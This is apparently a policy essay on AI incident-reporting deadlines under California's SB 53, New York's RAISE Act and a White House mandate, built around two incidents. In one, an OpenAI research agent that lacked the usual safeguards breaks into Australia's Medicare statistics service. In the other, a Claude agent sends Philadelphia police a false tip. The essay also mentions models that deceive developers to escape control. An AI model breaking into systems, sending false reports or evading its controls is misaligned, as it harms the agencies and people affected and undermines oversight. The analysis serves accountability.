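California's SB 53 has required the developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, lists three kinds. In the first, someone steals, tampers with or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), causing harm such as a death. In the second, harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In the third, a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt or killed. The enacted law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

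The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. That deadline was already in the bill, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar triggers but allows only 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

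Neither law would have required Anthropic to report the Philadelphia tip. It injured nobody, it came nowhere near a catastrophe, and the model wasn't trying to deceive its developer. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a small model and may fall below the level of computing power at which these laws apply. The same is largely true of another incident, in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. The deadlines are still a useful yardstick for how quickly each company acted:

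| | Philadelphia tip | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| The model acted | 18 July | 18 June |
| The developer discovered it | 28 September, after 72 days | By 12 August, after 55 days |
| The developer told the agency | 7 October, 9 days later | 10 September, 29 days later |
| Within 15 days of discovery? | Yes | No |
| Within 72 hours of discovery? | No | No |
| Did a trigger apply? | No | No |

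In both cases the longest delay came before the developer knew that anything had happened, and neither law limits that period. A shorter deadline would achieve little unless developers also had to monitor what their agents send to outside websites. Reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services, so a developer could have met every deadline without telling the police in Philadelphia.

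On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI, announced a broader requirement, first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). AI companies must notify the affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The affected parties would include a police department that receives a false tip. But the announcement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A week later, the force warned the companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

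### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises government documents showing that news of the breach spread slowly.

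OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 1 September, Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at its public address for reporting security problems. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

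The government is responsible for part of this delay. According to Tom's Hardware, the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, acknowledged that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. An unexpected message from a foreign company about its own AI breaking into Medicare could easily look like another hoax. OpenAI had used AI to write parts of the message, although Antena 3 cites a source who said people checked the final version. A call to a known government contact, or a sentence from Altman to Marles, would have prevented most of the doubt about who was writing.

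OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said it had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

His later view is right, for practical reasons as well as courtesy. Services Australia could examine its own servers and OpenAI couldn't, so telling the agency would have helped establish the facts. The hole in the website also stayed open while OpenAI investigated, and someone else might have found it. If an early notice turns out to be wrong, the agency loses perhaps a day's work.

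Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, which shows how much officials depend on voluntary honesty. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and supports mandatory reporting of breaches. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports that Australia is considering such a duty and that the government has sought advice on whether the breach was an offence.

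### Would broader duties flood the agencies?

Critics of SB 53 feared it would add paperwork even though its triggers were narrow. Albergotti (2025) reports in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that OpenAI compared the bill to California's environmental review law, which began as a simple requirement and came to cause long legal battles. An analyst writing for a technology trade group complained that the bill would punish missing paperwork instead of harm. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that it would formalize what the large companies already did.

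Broader duties would produce many more reports. OpenAI alone has told over 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Suppose 20 developers each sent a state office 50 minor reports a month. At half an hour per report, reading them would take 500 hours a month, which is full-time work for about three people. A serious report could easily wait among the minor ones, as OpenAI's email waited in the inbox at Services Australia.

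This is a good argument against sending every minor incident to a central office, but not against telling the agency concerned. The Philadelphia police would have received one message about one tip. A reasonable law would require developers to notify the affected agency as soon as they had good reason to believe that their AI system had sent false information or entered a computer system without permission. The central office would receive reports of serious cases immediately and a monthly summary of the rest, so it could still notice if the same model was causing problems in several cities.

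Companies may also look less carefully for errors if each one they find exposes them to a penalty. The Super Intelligence Force has urged regulators to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news page from the software vendor Emergent. It would be fair to lower the fine for a company that reports promptly, but not to protect it from claims by injured people, because they would then bear the cost of encouraging it to report.

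These deadlines are too long to help with a false report of an emergency in progress, since even the shortest in SB 53 is 24 hours. A developer whose agents can contact emergency services needs an immediate alert whenever an agent sends a report, and someone on duty to call the right dispatch centre.

The dispatcher then has to decide whether to believe the correction. A violent man who learns that his wife's phone has called for help could ring the centre, claim to work for an AI company and say that the call was a software error. The dispatcher should keep the officers on their way while the centre calls the company back to check whether it sent the correction.
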